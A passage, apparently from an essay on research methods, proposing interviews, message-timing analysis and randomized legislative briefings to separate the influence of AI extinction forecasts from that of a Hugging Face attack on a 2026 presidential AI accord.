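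Interviewers could question each drafter separately and soon, and ask which stronger measures they had rejected and why. They should check the answers against the documents, because officials may remember being influenced by the forecasts if they want credit for foresight, or by the attack if they want to seem practical.

Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* used statistics on the timing of messages to show that the public tends to pay attention to AI before federal policymakers do. It would be hard to use this method to separate the effects of forecasts from those of incidents in September 2026, when both filled the news together.

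*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) used field experiments to measure how staff briefings affect legislators' positions. A similar experiment could separate the effect of learning about the Hugging Face attack from the effect of hearing extinction forecasts. Researchers could randomly assign legislative offices to a briefing on the attack, on the forecasts, on both or on neither, and then record which bills the legislators support. This would show how such briefings affect legislators in general, but not why Trump signed the accord.

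Historians will need White House papers for that, and the law generally keeps a president's records closed to public requests until five years after he leaves office. If Trump serves his full term, his records will open to requests in January 2034.
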